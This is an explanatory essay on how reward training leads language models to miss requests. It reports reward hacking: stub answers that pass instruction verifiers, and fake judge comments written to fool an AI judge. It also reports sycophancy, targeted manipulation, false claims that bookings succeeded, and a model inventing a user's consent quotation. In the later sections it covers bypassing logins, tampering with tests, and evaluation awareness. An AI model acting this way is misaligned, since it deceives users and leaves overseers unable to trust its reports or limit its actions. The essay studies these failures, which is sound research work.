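However, small differences in rater accuracy can have a large effect in training. Suppose hurried raters prefer the right answer to the wrong one in 58% of comparisons, with no other bias. The Bradley-Terry reward gap is then 0.32, and at pressure 4 a policy that started at 50% accuracy would reach 78%. If the reward model has no information about the story, the gap is zero and the policy stays at 50%. Hurried raters would still cause trouble if the policy found arguments that exploited their haste, but their ratings would give it some incentive to be right. The policy would also need access to enough of the story to respond to that incentive.

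### What the reading result can still show

In the reading task, the policy had to answer a question about a story. Even before training, it usually couldn't, because it didn't have the relevant part of the story, and the reward gave it no credit for succeeding. The policy was therefore already missing the request, for reasons separate from seeking approval. Training then made its wrong answers more convincing. This apparent approval failure may have depended on using a reward that did not measure whether the policy had answered the question.

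The human measurements are still valid despite this criticism. The judges had the passage, so their errors did not come from the gap in the reward model's input. The policy had learned to score well with a reward model that had no access to the full passage, and its arguments also worked on people who could check the passage but had little time. This shows that persuasion can carry over from a reward model to people, but it is not evidence that the same thing would happen if the reward model had the full text too.

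More recent work shows that a policy can learn to fool a judge even when the judge has all the text. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on maths problems, using a weaker AI model as the judge instead of human raters. The judge received the whole problem and the policy's written solution. On problems outside the training set, the policy's accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell, while its reward kept rising and the judge's verdicts became less reliable indicators of correctness.

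The policy had learned to write in an authoritative tone, to declare problems flawed, and to insert comments that posed as the judge's own. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. A person would probably not be fooled by a fake note from themselves, so this trick may not carry over to human raters. The order of events is still informative, because the policy first got better at what it was asked to do and later lost some of that progress by exploiting the judge.

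Kenton and colleagues also tried helping the judge by training the same policy as a critic that argued against each solution. Accuracy then peaked at about 75% and held up as training continued. This approximates a test of whether the policy misses fewer requests when raters have better tools, and the result suggests that fooling the judge had caused the later mistakes. However, the version with a critic also used a learning rate four times lower, which could have delayed a decline.

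In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, which the judge favoured. When the judge compared two solutions, as raters do in RLHF, the policy learned to exploit the judge sooner than when the judge saw one solution at a time.

### The programming result

The re-examination did not overturn the programming result. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A policy with little space may write dense code that is harder for judges to follow, and one given only part of the problem may add complicated code to cover cases the missing text might specify. But the team did not retrain the programming policy, and in the LessWrong version they say they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect.

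Of the three settings, programming gives the best evidence of an approval failure. Most of the problem descriptions were complete, and the reward was connected to the request, since a program has to do something right to pass even two easy tests. Yet judges approved many more faulty programs after training than before.

The programming experiment is still not a full example of RLHF, because it didn't train a reward model on ratings of programs. The policy learned to pass simple tests. The judges relied on similar tests, so they approved its programs more often. Correctness hardly changed, so training made the policy's failures harder to find without making them more common.

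## What happens when a program checks the instructions instead of a rater

The programming policy in the last section learned from automatic tests instead of ratings. Developers now train models to follow instructions in much the same way, using programs called verifiers instead of raters and reward models. If a policy starts to miss requests under this training, pleasing raters can't be the cause.

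### How a verifier pays for a constraint

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) add one or more constraints to ordinary requests and write a short Python function to check each type of constraint. One constraint in IFBench, their test set of 300 prompts, requires the answer to include exactly N numbers. If N is five, the function returns 1 when the answer contains exactly five numbers and 0 otherwise. In training, the reward is a weighted sum of such results.

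The function takes only the answer as input, because the count doesn't depend on the user's request. The check is exact and takes little compute, but it gives "1 2 3 4 5" the same reward as a good recipe with five quantities in it.

By the covariance rule, that alone wouldn't make answers worse. But emptiness often correlates with this reward, because a short answer has fewer chances to break a constraint. For example, a one-word answer can't break a rule against using any word twice.

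Suppose 5% of the base policy's answers are stubs of a few words and the rest are full answers. The stubs meet the constraint 90% of the time. An answer earns 1 if it meets the constraint and 0 otherwise.

| How often full answers meet the constraint | Stubs before training | Stubs at pressure 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 6% |
| 30% | 5% | 13% |
| 2% | 5% | 56% |

If full answers almost never pass the program's checks, most of the answers that earn reward are stubs, so training makes stubs more common. This effect is weak when full answers usually pass.

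### Answers that pass the check and little else

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in leading models. A program scored whether each IFBench answer met its constraints, and three language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated from 1 to 10 how well the answer dealt with the underlying request.

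DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation, which the judges scored 9.33 on average. When the prompt also asked for exactly five numbers, its whole reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This met the constraint but scored 2.00. Models that met more constraints tended to score lower for quality, even though all of them answered well when the constraint was left off.

Those models had gone through many kinds of training, so Yoon and colleagues also compared released versions of OLMo 3 from before and after its final reinforcement learning stage. In all three pairs, the later version met more constraints and gave worse answers. This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of training on constraints that a program checks. According to the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the stage also covered maths, code and general chat, and some of the rewards came from a language-model judge.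 In the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the stage raised the IFBench score from 28.3% to 41.6% and slightly raised the win rate on the general requests in AlpacaEval 2, from 50.6% to 52.1%, so the model probably didn't get worse at answering questions in general. As with DeepSeek, the answers seem to get worse when the prompt contains a constraint that a program could check.

In a controlled test, Yoon and colleagues trained five policies with the verifier's reward. Four were Qwen3 models, with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and with or without step-by-step reasoning, and the fifth was an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, but quality fell in all five policies, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell most for constraints on words, which were hardest for the base policies, and those answers also became much shorter. When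 a user asked for an explanation of a Python function with no word used more than five times, the trained policy replied "config".

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, tracked the decline during training. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on constraints from the same source and sampled 200 answers every 10 steps. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180, when the reward had levelled off at its maximum, and to 18 by step 390. By then, 38% of answers had fewer than 30 words and still earned at least 0.8 out of 1. In one case, the model got full marks for answering "China" to a prompt that asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times.

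The shortcut can be repetition as well as brevity. Pyatkin and colleagues show a policy's answer to a prompt that posed a maths problem about a flower shop and asked for at least 972 words, several keywords and some highlighted text. The policy repeated the highlighted keywords over and over and never attempted the problem.

### The part of the goal that the verifier leaves out

Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. Write x for the request, c for the constraint and y for the answer. The goal is an answer that is likely given both the request and the constraint:

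p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the best answer is the one that maximises

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term measures whether the answer meets the constraint, which the verifier checks. The second measures how likely the answer would be as a reply to the request alone. "No. 0 1 2 3 4," is a very unlikely reply to a question that doesn't mention numbers, so the second term would count heavily against it, but the verifier's reward leaves that term out.

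This works better as a reason to try a repair than as proof of the cause. The usual KL penalty already discourages unlikely answers, although it was very weak in these runs and compares answers with the base policy's answers to the whole prompt, including the constraint. A likely answer also isn't necessarily good. When Yoon and colleagues simply added a bonus that grew with the second term, the policy learned to repeat itself, because repeated phrases are easy to predict.

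Their repair, CALIF, therefore pays for likelihood only within a range:

1. Before training, the base policy answers each request twice, once with the constraint and once without it.
2. The base policy then calculates how likely each of these answers is as a reply to the request alone, as an average log-probability per token. The answer written with the constraint sets the lower bound, and the one written without it sets the upper bound.
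3. During training, a frozen copy of the base policy scores every new answer in the same way.
4. An answer below the range earns only the verifier's reward. An answer within the range earns an extra 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. An answer above the range earns nothing, because it may be repetitive.

Suppose there is one constraint and the bounds for the likelihood score are −1.5 and −1.0. An answer that meets the constraint earns 1 if its score is −5.0, 1.1 if it is −1.2, and 0 if it is −0.6. The 0.1 bonus is too small to make up for a missed constraint, so it mostly affects the ranking of answers that do equally well on the constraints.

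Averaged over the five policies, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64%, and quality ended at 4.59, slightly above its starting level. The 7.66-point gain in constraint satisfaction was a little under half of the gain from the verifier alone. The table shows what each part of the method contributed in the smallest model, without step-by-step reasoning.

| Training of Qwen3 1.7B | Constraints met | Quality | Average length in tokens |
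|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Verifier and unlimited likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |

The policy went back to writing stubs without the lower bound, and its answers got longer and worse without the upper bound. A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute. At the strength that brought quality back to 3.98, the policy had learned almost nothing and met only 23.0% of constraints.

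### Do the quality scores mean anything?

Language models gave these quality scores, and they have biases of their own. Their instructions included depth and creativity as criteria, which probably favours longer answers. They also rated each answer against the request without its constraint. If a user asks for every fourth word to be in French, a model scoring without that constraint will mark down an answer that complies. Some loss of quality may therefore result simply from doing what the user asked.

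Meeting more constraints can't explain the whole drop in quality. Yoon and colleagues found that on prompts where a policy met the constraints both before and after training, quality still fell by 1.26 points with the verifier's reward and didn't change with CALIF. On prompts where the policy met the constraints only after training, quality fell by 2.05 points with the verifier and 0.28 with CALIF. The judges weren't simply favouring longer answers either, since the longest answers in the table above got the lowest score.

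Tests based on rubrics leave less room for a judge's taste because they break each request into specific criteria. Yoon and colleagues ran three such tests, which gave nine measures for each of the five policies. Training with the verifier alone improved on the base policy in 14 of the 45 comparisons, and CALIF improved on it in 40. One of the tests, ComplexBench, scores usefulness and format separately. Averaged over the five policies, training with the verifier alone raised the format score from 53% to 56% but lowered the usefulness score from 58% to 51%. With CALIF, the format score was 54% and the usefulness score was 58%. Language models still do much of the marking, so these tests only partly answer the objection.

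A program can also detect some of the empty answers. In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts that each invite a particular shortcut, then searched the answers for it. One prompt asks for a blog post title inside double angle brackets, and a policy that takes the shortcut returns the word "title" in brackets, which passes a check for brackets. When the reward came only from programs, a 7-billion-parameter policy took a shortcut on up to 66% of these prompts. The prompts are traps, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, but it doesn't depend on any judge's opinion of quality.

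There is strong evidence that policies can learn to miss requests even when their reward doesn't depend on anyone's approval, so optimising for approval can't be the only cause of these failures.

### Meeting a constraint and doing the task

When the policy answered "China", it followed the one sentence in the prompt that a program was checking and ignored the other, which asked for a chapter. Such answers aren't too literal, because a literal response would have included the chapter. The question about Einstein failing mathematics is different, because there the literal and intended requests do differ.

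The task and the constraint sometimes conflict. One example is the rule that each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet, which Malik and colleagues left out of their test. Pyatkin and colleagues checked IFBench by hand and removed prompts on which a model could satisfy only the task or only the constraint. Impossible prompts therefore can't explain most of the low-quality answers on IFBench, although a strict constraint may still make a good answer harder to write.

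One remedy is to write the task as requirements that can be checked and reward the model for meeting them. Goldstein and colleagues built a training dataset, LIFT-Train, in which the model is asked for a document on a given topic, usually with an outline, and the constraints apply to particular sections. A program checks constraints on form, such as using the word "tournament" at least three times, while a language model judges whether a section meets constraints on content, such as explaining how a championship began.

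With this data, the median answer stayed between 389 and 534 words throughout training, and no high-scoring answer had fewer than 30 words. Asking for a document with several sections would keep answers long anyway, so Goldstein and colleagues also trained on a version without outlines, written in the style of the original prompts, and answers didn't collapse there either. The content requirements most likely prevented the collapse, although the topics also differed from those in the original data. Under the stated scoring weights, a document that met only the formal constraints could still receive a substantial part of the reward, but less than one that also covered the topic.

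The improvement outside the benchmark was small, however.

| Test | Before training | Original constraint data | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| LIFT's own test | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| AdvancedIF (expert-written rubrics) | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| ComplexBench | 32.4% | 31.6% | 32.7% |

LIFT-Train avoided the damage but hardly taught the policy to meet new kinds of constraint. The large gain on LIFT's own test is hard to interpret because the same scoring function supplied the reward. LIFT's judge is also lenient, passing 45 of 78 answers that people said had failed a requirement. A policy trained for longer might learn to write sections that satisfy the judge without containing what the user wanted, which would bring back a form of approval failure.

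### Combining a verifier with a judge or a preference model

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to keep the model from neglecting the task by adding an ordinary preference reward model. An answer that earns reward from the verifier gains another 1 if the reward model scores it above 7, roughly that model's average score, and loses 0.5 if it doesn't. An answer that earns nothing from the verifier gets no bonus.

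Guo and colleagues use a stricter reward. A language model judge infers what the user wanted and checks whether the answer provides it. The reward is 1 only if the answer passes this check and all the constraint checks. The table compares the rewards for a prompt with one constraint, assuming that a passing check is worth 1 and that the judge and the reward model both rate the stub as inadequate.

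| Answer | Verifier only | With preference model | With intent check | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, meets the constraint | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Stub, meets the constraint | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Full answer, misses the constraint | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the preference model and with CALIF, the stub still earns more than a full answer that has one number too many, though most users would surely prefer the full answer. Only the intent check removes the stub's advantage, but it still gives the full answer no credit. A policy that almost never satisfies everything at once then has very little to learn from. Guo and colleagues deal with this by removing prompts on which all eight trial answers failed.

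Adding a preference model or an intent check to the verifier helped. Training Tülu 3 with the verifier alone raised its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6% but cut its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 33.5% to 21.3%. With the preference model added, the win rate was 31.6%, close to its starting point, but the IFBench score was only 30.0%. In the main comparison by Guo and colleagues, the intent check cut the shortcut rate on the trap prompts from 14.5% to 7.6%, and their 7-billion-parameter policy still improved from 73% to 84% on IFEval. A KL penalty without the intent check left the shortcut rate high.

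AlpacaEval 2 also measures preference, so a preference model might raise the win rate by making answers more appealing without making them more useful. Giving a fixed bonus above a threshold limits this, because the policy gains nothing by pushing the score higher. But the policy can still reach the threshold by writing longer or more confident-sounding answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) notes that developers can optimise against verifiers for much longer than against preference models before the policy starts to exploit them. Adding a preference model to a verifier may therefore shorten the useful part of a training run.

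Yoon and colleagues found a hint of this when they replaced CALIF's likelihood bonus with a bonus for answers that a language-model judge scored above average. With the stronger of two judges, Tülu 3 scored 5.43 for quality, compared with 5.23 under CALIF, but it met fewer constraints and did worse on all nine rubric measures. The judge used in training had the same instructions as the judge that measured quality, so training had in effect optimised the policy for that measure. Results for a Qwen3 model were more mixed.

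*VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) also combines programs with a judge, but asks the judge narrower questions. Programs check length, format and keywords, while a reasoning model checks constraints such as style and content. The reward is the average of the two results. Training with this reward raised the IFEval score of one version of Tülu 3 from 68% to 85% and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 8% to 22%. A second model's win rate slipped from 16.6% to 15.5%. The Tülu 3 model had been trained only to imitate example answers, so it had much more to gain than the model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained, which had already been through preference training.

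The choice of constraints may matter as much as the judge. Peng and colleagues started from existing answers and had a language model describe constraints that those answers already met, so they knew each prompt had a reasonable answer. Constraints added at random can be so awkward that a stub answer is the easiest way to comply.

A smaller model can also do the judging. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, trained a classifier to judge constraints that a program can't check. They treated answers written with a constraint in the prompt as examples that met it, and answers written without it as examples that didn't. Training with this classifier, programs that checked the other constraints, and some maths and science problems improved constraint following in all eight models. Scores on a separate writing test rose slightly for seven of them and fell from 7.6 to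 7.1 for the other. Training on constraints evidently doesn't have to ruin the answers, though none of these comparisons shows which part of the training preserved their quality.

### How far the comparison carries over to RLHF

The best reward models nearly always reject an answer to the wrong question but often miss a broken constraint. A verifier catches every broken constraint it was written to check, but it accepts an answer to the wrong question. Training on any incomplete reward, including rater approval, can sacrifice whatever the reward leaves out, and is most likely to do so when that makes it easier to score well on what the reward measures.

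These particular failures don't carry over to RLHF, because raters would notice a one-word chapter and RLHF would tend to train it away. The fall in quality in these runs therefore isn't an estimate of what RLHF does to ordinary requests. We also can't use these runs to work out what share of the requests missed after RLHF comes from pleasing raters, since flattery and a confident tone have no effect on a program that counts words.

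They also don't establish that replacing raters with programs prevents sycophancy. Yang and colleagues found that sycophancy rose in OLMo 3's final stage, but either the verifiers or the language-model judge could have caused the rise.

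## What released assistants show

The companies that make the most widely used assistants publish far less about their training than the developers of OLMo 3 did, and they tend to explain it only after something has gone wrong. OpenAI did so in spring 2025, after an update caused ChatGPT to flatter its users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. The new version endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article about the episode, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT wrote. The answer followed the literal request, so it could have passed a test of instruction-following.

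By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to giving short-term feedback too much weight (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 29 April 2025). Three days later it gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Its reinforcement learning combined several reward signals, for whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the company's written rules, and whether users liked them. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of a user, and brought in fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these changes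 had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately could do this. Suppose the main signal scores correcting a false belief 0.5 above agreeing with it, while user feedback scores agreeing 1.0 above correcting. The reward is a weighted average of the two, with 20% of the weight on user feedback, and the base policy agrees 40% of the time. One change raises the weight on user feedback to 30%. Another cuts the main signal's margin for corrections from 0.5 to 0.3.

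| Reward | Advantage of agreement | Agreement after training at pressure 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original mix | −0.20 | 23% |
| More weight on user feedback | −0.05 | 35% |
| Weaker main signal | −0.04 | 36% |
| Both changes | +0.09 | 49% |

With either change alone, training still makes the policy agree less than it did at the start. With both, training makes it agree more.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and qualified it with "may" and "likely". Restoring the old version brought back more balanced answers, which links the flattery to the update. But the update contained several changes, and OpenAI published no comparison of models trained with and without users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It didn't say what was in the main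 reward signal. If that signal included paid raters' judgments, those judgments may have restrained sycophancy until the user feedback outweighed them.

### Why nobody stopped the launch

OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update on maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. A small group of users also liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, while others were more concerned about its change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its launch process didn't test for it. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the users' approval and released the update.

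User approval therefore counted twice, in the training reward and in the decision to launch. Releasing the version users like most works like best-of-N selection applied to whole models. It can favour a flattering version even if developers never trained on user feedback.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release. Later models were less sycophantic. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists sycophancy scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for GPT-5's main model and 4 for its reasoning model on its page *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*. A companion page, *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, reports that the prevalence of sycophancy in the main model fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These figures show that developers can reduce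 sycophancy substantially once they measure it, but not which change in training caused the reduction.

### Users are not paid raters

A reward from thumbs-up buttons is not strictly RLHF as defined here, because users make the judgments. Their judgments probably help with request failures, because users don't have to guess what they meant, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

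Approval failures are probably worse with user feedback. Shapira and colleagues expect sycophancy to increase when users judge answers to their own prompts. Users also usually see only one answer, so they can't compare a flattering reply with one that corrects them.

Users also reveal things about themselves in the conversation, which lets a policy adapt to the person who will judge it. Unless paid raters chat with the model themselves, they usually judge responses to prompts that contain no information about them, so a policy can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters.

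Suppose encouraging a harmful plan gains 2 points with the 2% of users who want encouragement and loses 2 points with everyone else. A policy that couldn't tell users apart would lose 1.92 points on average by encouraging harmful plans, so training would remove the behaviour. If the conversation reveals who wants encouragement, the optimal policy treats the two groups separately. At pressure 4, a policy that started by encouraging 1% of harmful plans would encourage 97% of those from users who want encouragement and almost none from the rest. The size of the group doesn't affect this optimum, though real training has fewer examples to learn from when the group is small.

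### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) appeared about five months before the GPT-4o update and tested whether training would find such a minority. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. In each round, the researchers trained Llama towards conversations with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

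In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. When all the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the policy learned to encourage them within a few rounds. When only 2% did, the policy learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and encourage them, while still giving the others appropriate advice.

In another setting, the two failures can combine. A user asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The assistant couldn't make the booking, and the best available answer was to admit it. Simulated users tended to rate that answer badly. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded, asked for more details as if nothing had happened, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

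Williams and colleagues then had another language model screen out harmful conversations before each round of training. The policy stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users from making the bookings they asked for. This is a request failure caused by training for approval. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data.

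The trained policies often scored about the same as before on public tests of sycophancy. The therapy policy trained with 2% of users susceptible showed no difference. Adding safety data improved scores on these tests without fixing the behaviour. A policy can therefore have a good average score for sycophancy and still be seriously sycophantic towards a few users.

These experiments used simulated users, not real people. The researchers wrote the instructions that made these users reward bad answers, and they chose settings where they expected trouble. They got similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the effect isn't limited to one small model. But how much harm this would do in practice depends on how often real users give such ratings, which simulations can't determine. In the later GPT-4o update, real user feedback coincided with more flattery, though the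 accounts describe a general change in tone, not targeting of particular people.

### Both failures in one audit

Developers now publish system cards, which report how a model did in tests before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, covers both failures in a single audit. An AI investigator played users, set up tools and tried to draw out bad behaviour in about 4,100 sessions based on some 2,100 scenarios. A judge model then scored each session on several dozen kinds of behaviour.

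Anthropic counted unprompted excessive praise, agreement or apology as sycophancy, and separately scored how far a new Claude model ignored explicit limits that a user or developer had set on its actions. The new model was less sycophantic overall than earlier Claude models and much less likely to ignore those limits. It was also less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

The model was, however, slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5 to bypass steps that required a person's permission. In one case from Anthropic's internal use, the model needed a user's explicit consent to delete something and supplied a quotation the user had never written. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. The invented quotation satisfied a check but would not have pleased the user, so this looks more like eagerness to finish the task than an attempt to win approval.

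Reducing sycophancy can also make other behaviour worse. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more often discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Mythos 5.1 also did worse than Mythos 5 on this measure and on warmth. Similarly, Fein and colleagues' repair to reward models reduced helpful agreement as well as harmful agreement.

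*How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, a 2026 study by Anthropic quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, used an automatic classifier to measure how common sycophancy is in real conversations, which simulated scenarios can't show. The criteria were whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. The classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate across all uses of Claude would probably be lower than 9%, because the study covered only requests for guidance, where users have plenty of opportunities to seek agreement.

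### Staying within the task

OpenAI's recent tests focus on models that use software to carry out tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI put models in simulated workplaces just after they had met a barrier, such as a message denying access to a file. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra tried to get around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built this test after it finished training Astra.

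In coding tasks chosen to elicit misreporting, Astra gave misleading final reports about a quarter as often as Sol. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't available, Astra failed to mention this a tenth as often as Sol. Misreporting is close to an approval failure, because a false report makes the work look better than it is. But it differs from sycophancy, because a model could report its work honestly and still flatter the user.

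Another test gave the models ambiguous instructions in realistic email, browsing and sales software, with many ways to cause accidental harm. The table shows how often the models did something unwanted, such as making an unauthorised purchase.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| No rules on when to ask the user first | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With such rules in the instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |

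Written rules cut Sol's failure rate by more than half, which suggests many of its failures involved limits the user evidently meant but hadn't stated. Astra did nearly as well without the rules, so it seems to have become better at inferring those limits.

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorised task and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model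 also failed to follow instructions and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

None of these reports traces the problems to human ratings. OpenAI expected the model to be much better at working without human help. Training for long independent tasks could have caused the same problems, but that is also a guess.

### Do the two failures move together?

The table sets out the comparisons that include something close to each failure.

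| Model | Flattery or misleading reports | Instructions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o after the April 2025 update | More flattery | No clear change known; general tests looked good |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Less sycophancy, fewer false claims of finished work | Ignores explicit limits much less, but bypasses permission steps slightly more than Opus 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Fewer misleading reports | Gets around barriers less |
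| GPT-6.1 Astra, not released | Worse at reporting its actions | Worse at staying within its task |

The 2026 models mostly improved on both flattery and instruction-following or got worse on both. The GPT-4o update suggests that one can get worse without the other, since flattery rose sharply without any obvious loss on tests of ability. But OpenAI published no separate results for instruction-following, so the evidence from that update is incomplete.

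The 2026 results don't show that one failure causes the other. Developers now work on both at once, and a more capable model may do better at many things for unrelated reasons. A company that tests for both failures before launch will also mostly release models that do well on both, so released models would tend to improve on both even if the failures were unrelated. The public learned of GPT-6.1 Astra's results only because OpenAI had to explain a cancelled launch.

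Models that recognise tests also make the evidence harder to interpret. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a finding about Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released in November alongside its general-access version, Claude Fable 5.2. Using tools that examine a model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. If a model is more careful whenever it detects a test, its scores for sycophancy and for ignoring limits could both improve without a matching change in ordinary use.

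Independent researchers have mostly tested one failure at a time, as Sathyanathan and colleagues did with false claims and Yoon and colleagues did with constraints. To find out whether the two failures are related, researchers would need to score many versions of the same model on both.

### Rewards that come from neither users nor raters

Current assistants learn from a mixture of human ratings, feedback written by other models and automatic checks. Anthropic still pays crowdworkers to choose between answers, but it also trains Claude in simulated computer environments that reward completed tasks. Some of Anthropic's clearest evidence about what causes failures comes from those environments.

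While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that a small fraction of the tasks showed a login screen but gave the model no password. The model could earn more reward by guessing a common password or creating a new access key to get past the login. Anthropic then built a test that also withheld the password, using simulated computers that had not shown this problem in training. Every Claude model in production tried to obtain credentials in every run. Mythos 5.1 attempted something more serious, such as tampering with the test system, in about 20% of runs.

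If a user asks for a task without supplying a password and the model breaks in, it has missed the request by doing more than the user meant. Training could reward this without any rater liking it. Anthropic didn't compare models trained with and without the flawed tasks, and all its models behaved this way, so those tasks may not be the whole explanation. Still, about half of the computer-use environments rewarded such shortcuts or made them possible, and the company has removed those environments from future training until it can fix them.

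### The failures that people notice

Public incidents are a poor guide to which failure is more common, because a fault is easier to notice when it looks the same to everyone. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a fault that reached one in 10,000 of them would affect 50,000 people a week. If they all received the same extravagant praise, they would recognise it in each other's screenshots, but if ChatGPT ignored a different instruction from each of them, most would rephrase the request and carry on.

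Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, covers scattered problems like these. For example, the model sometimes ends its turn before the work is done, or repeats existing code instead of merging it. Developers can work around each problem with a better prompt, and none is likely to get much press coverage.

Mild flattery can escape notice because the people who receive it tend to be satisfied, whereas a missed instruction gives the user a reason to press thumbs-down. Users who tried the GPT-4o update before its launch liked it, and OpenAI withdrew it only after the flattery had become hard to miss.
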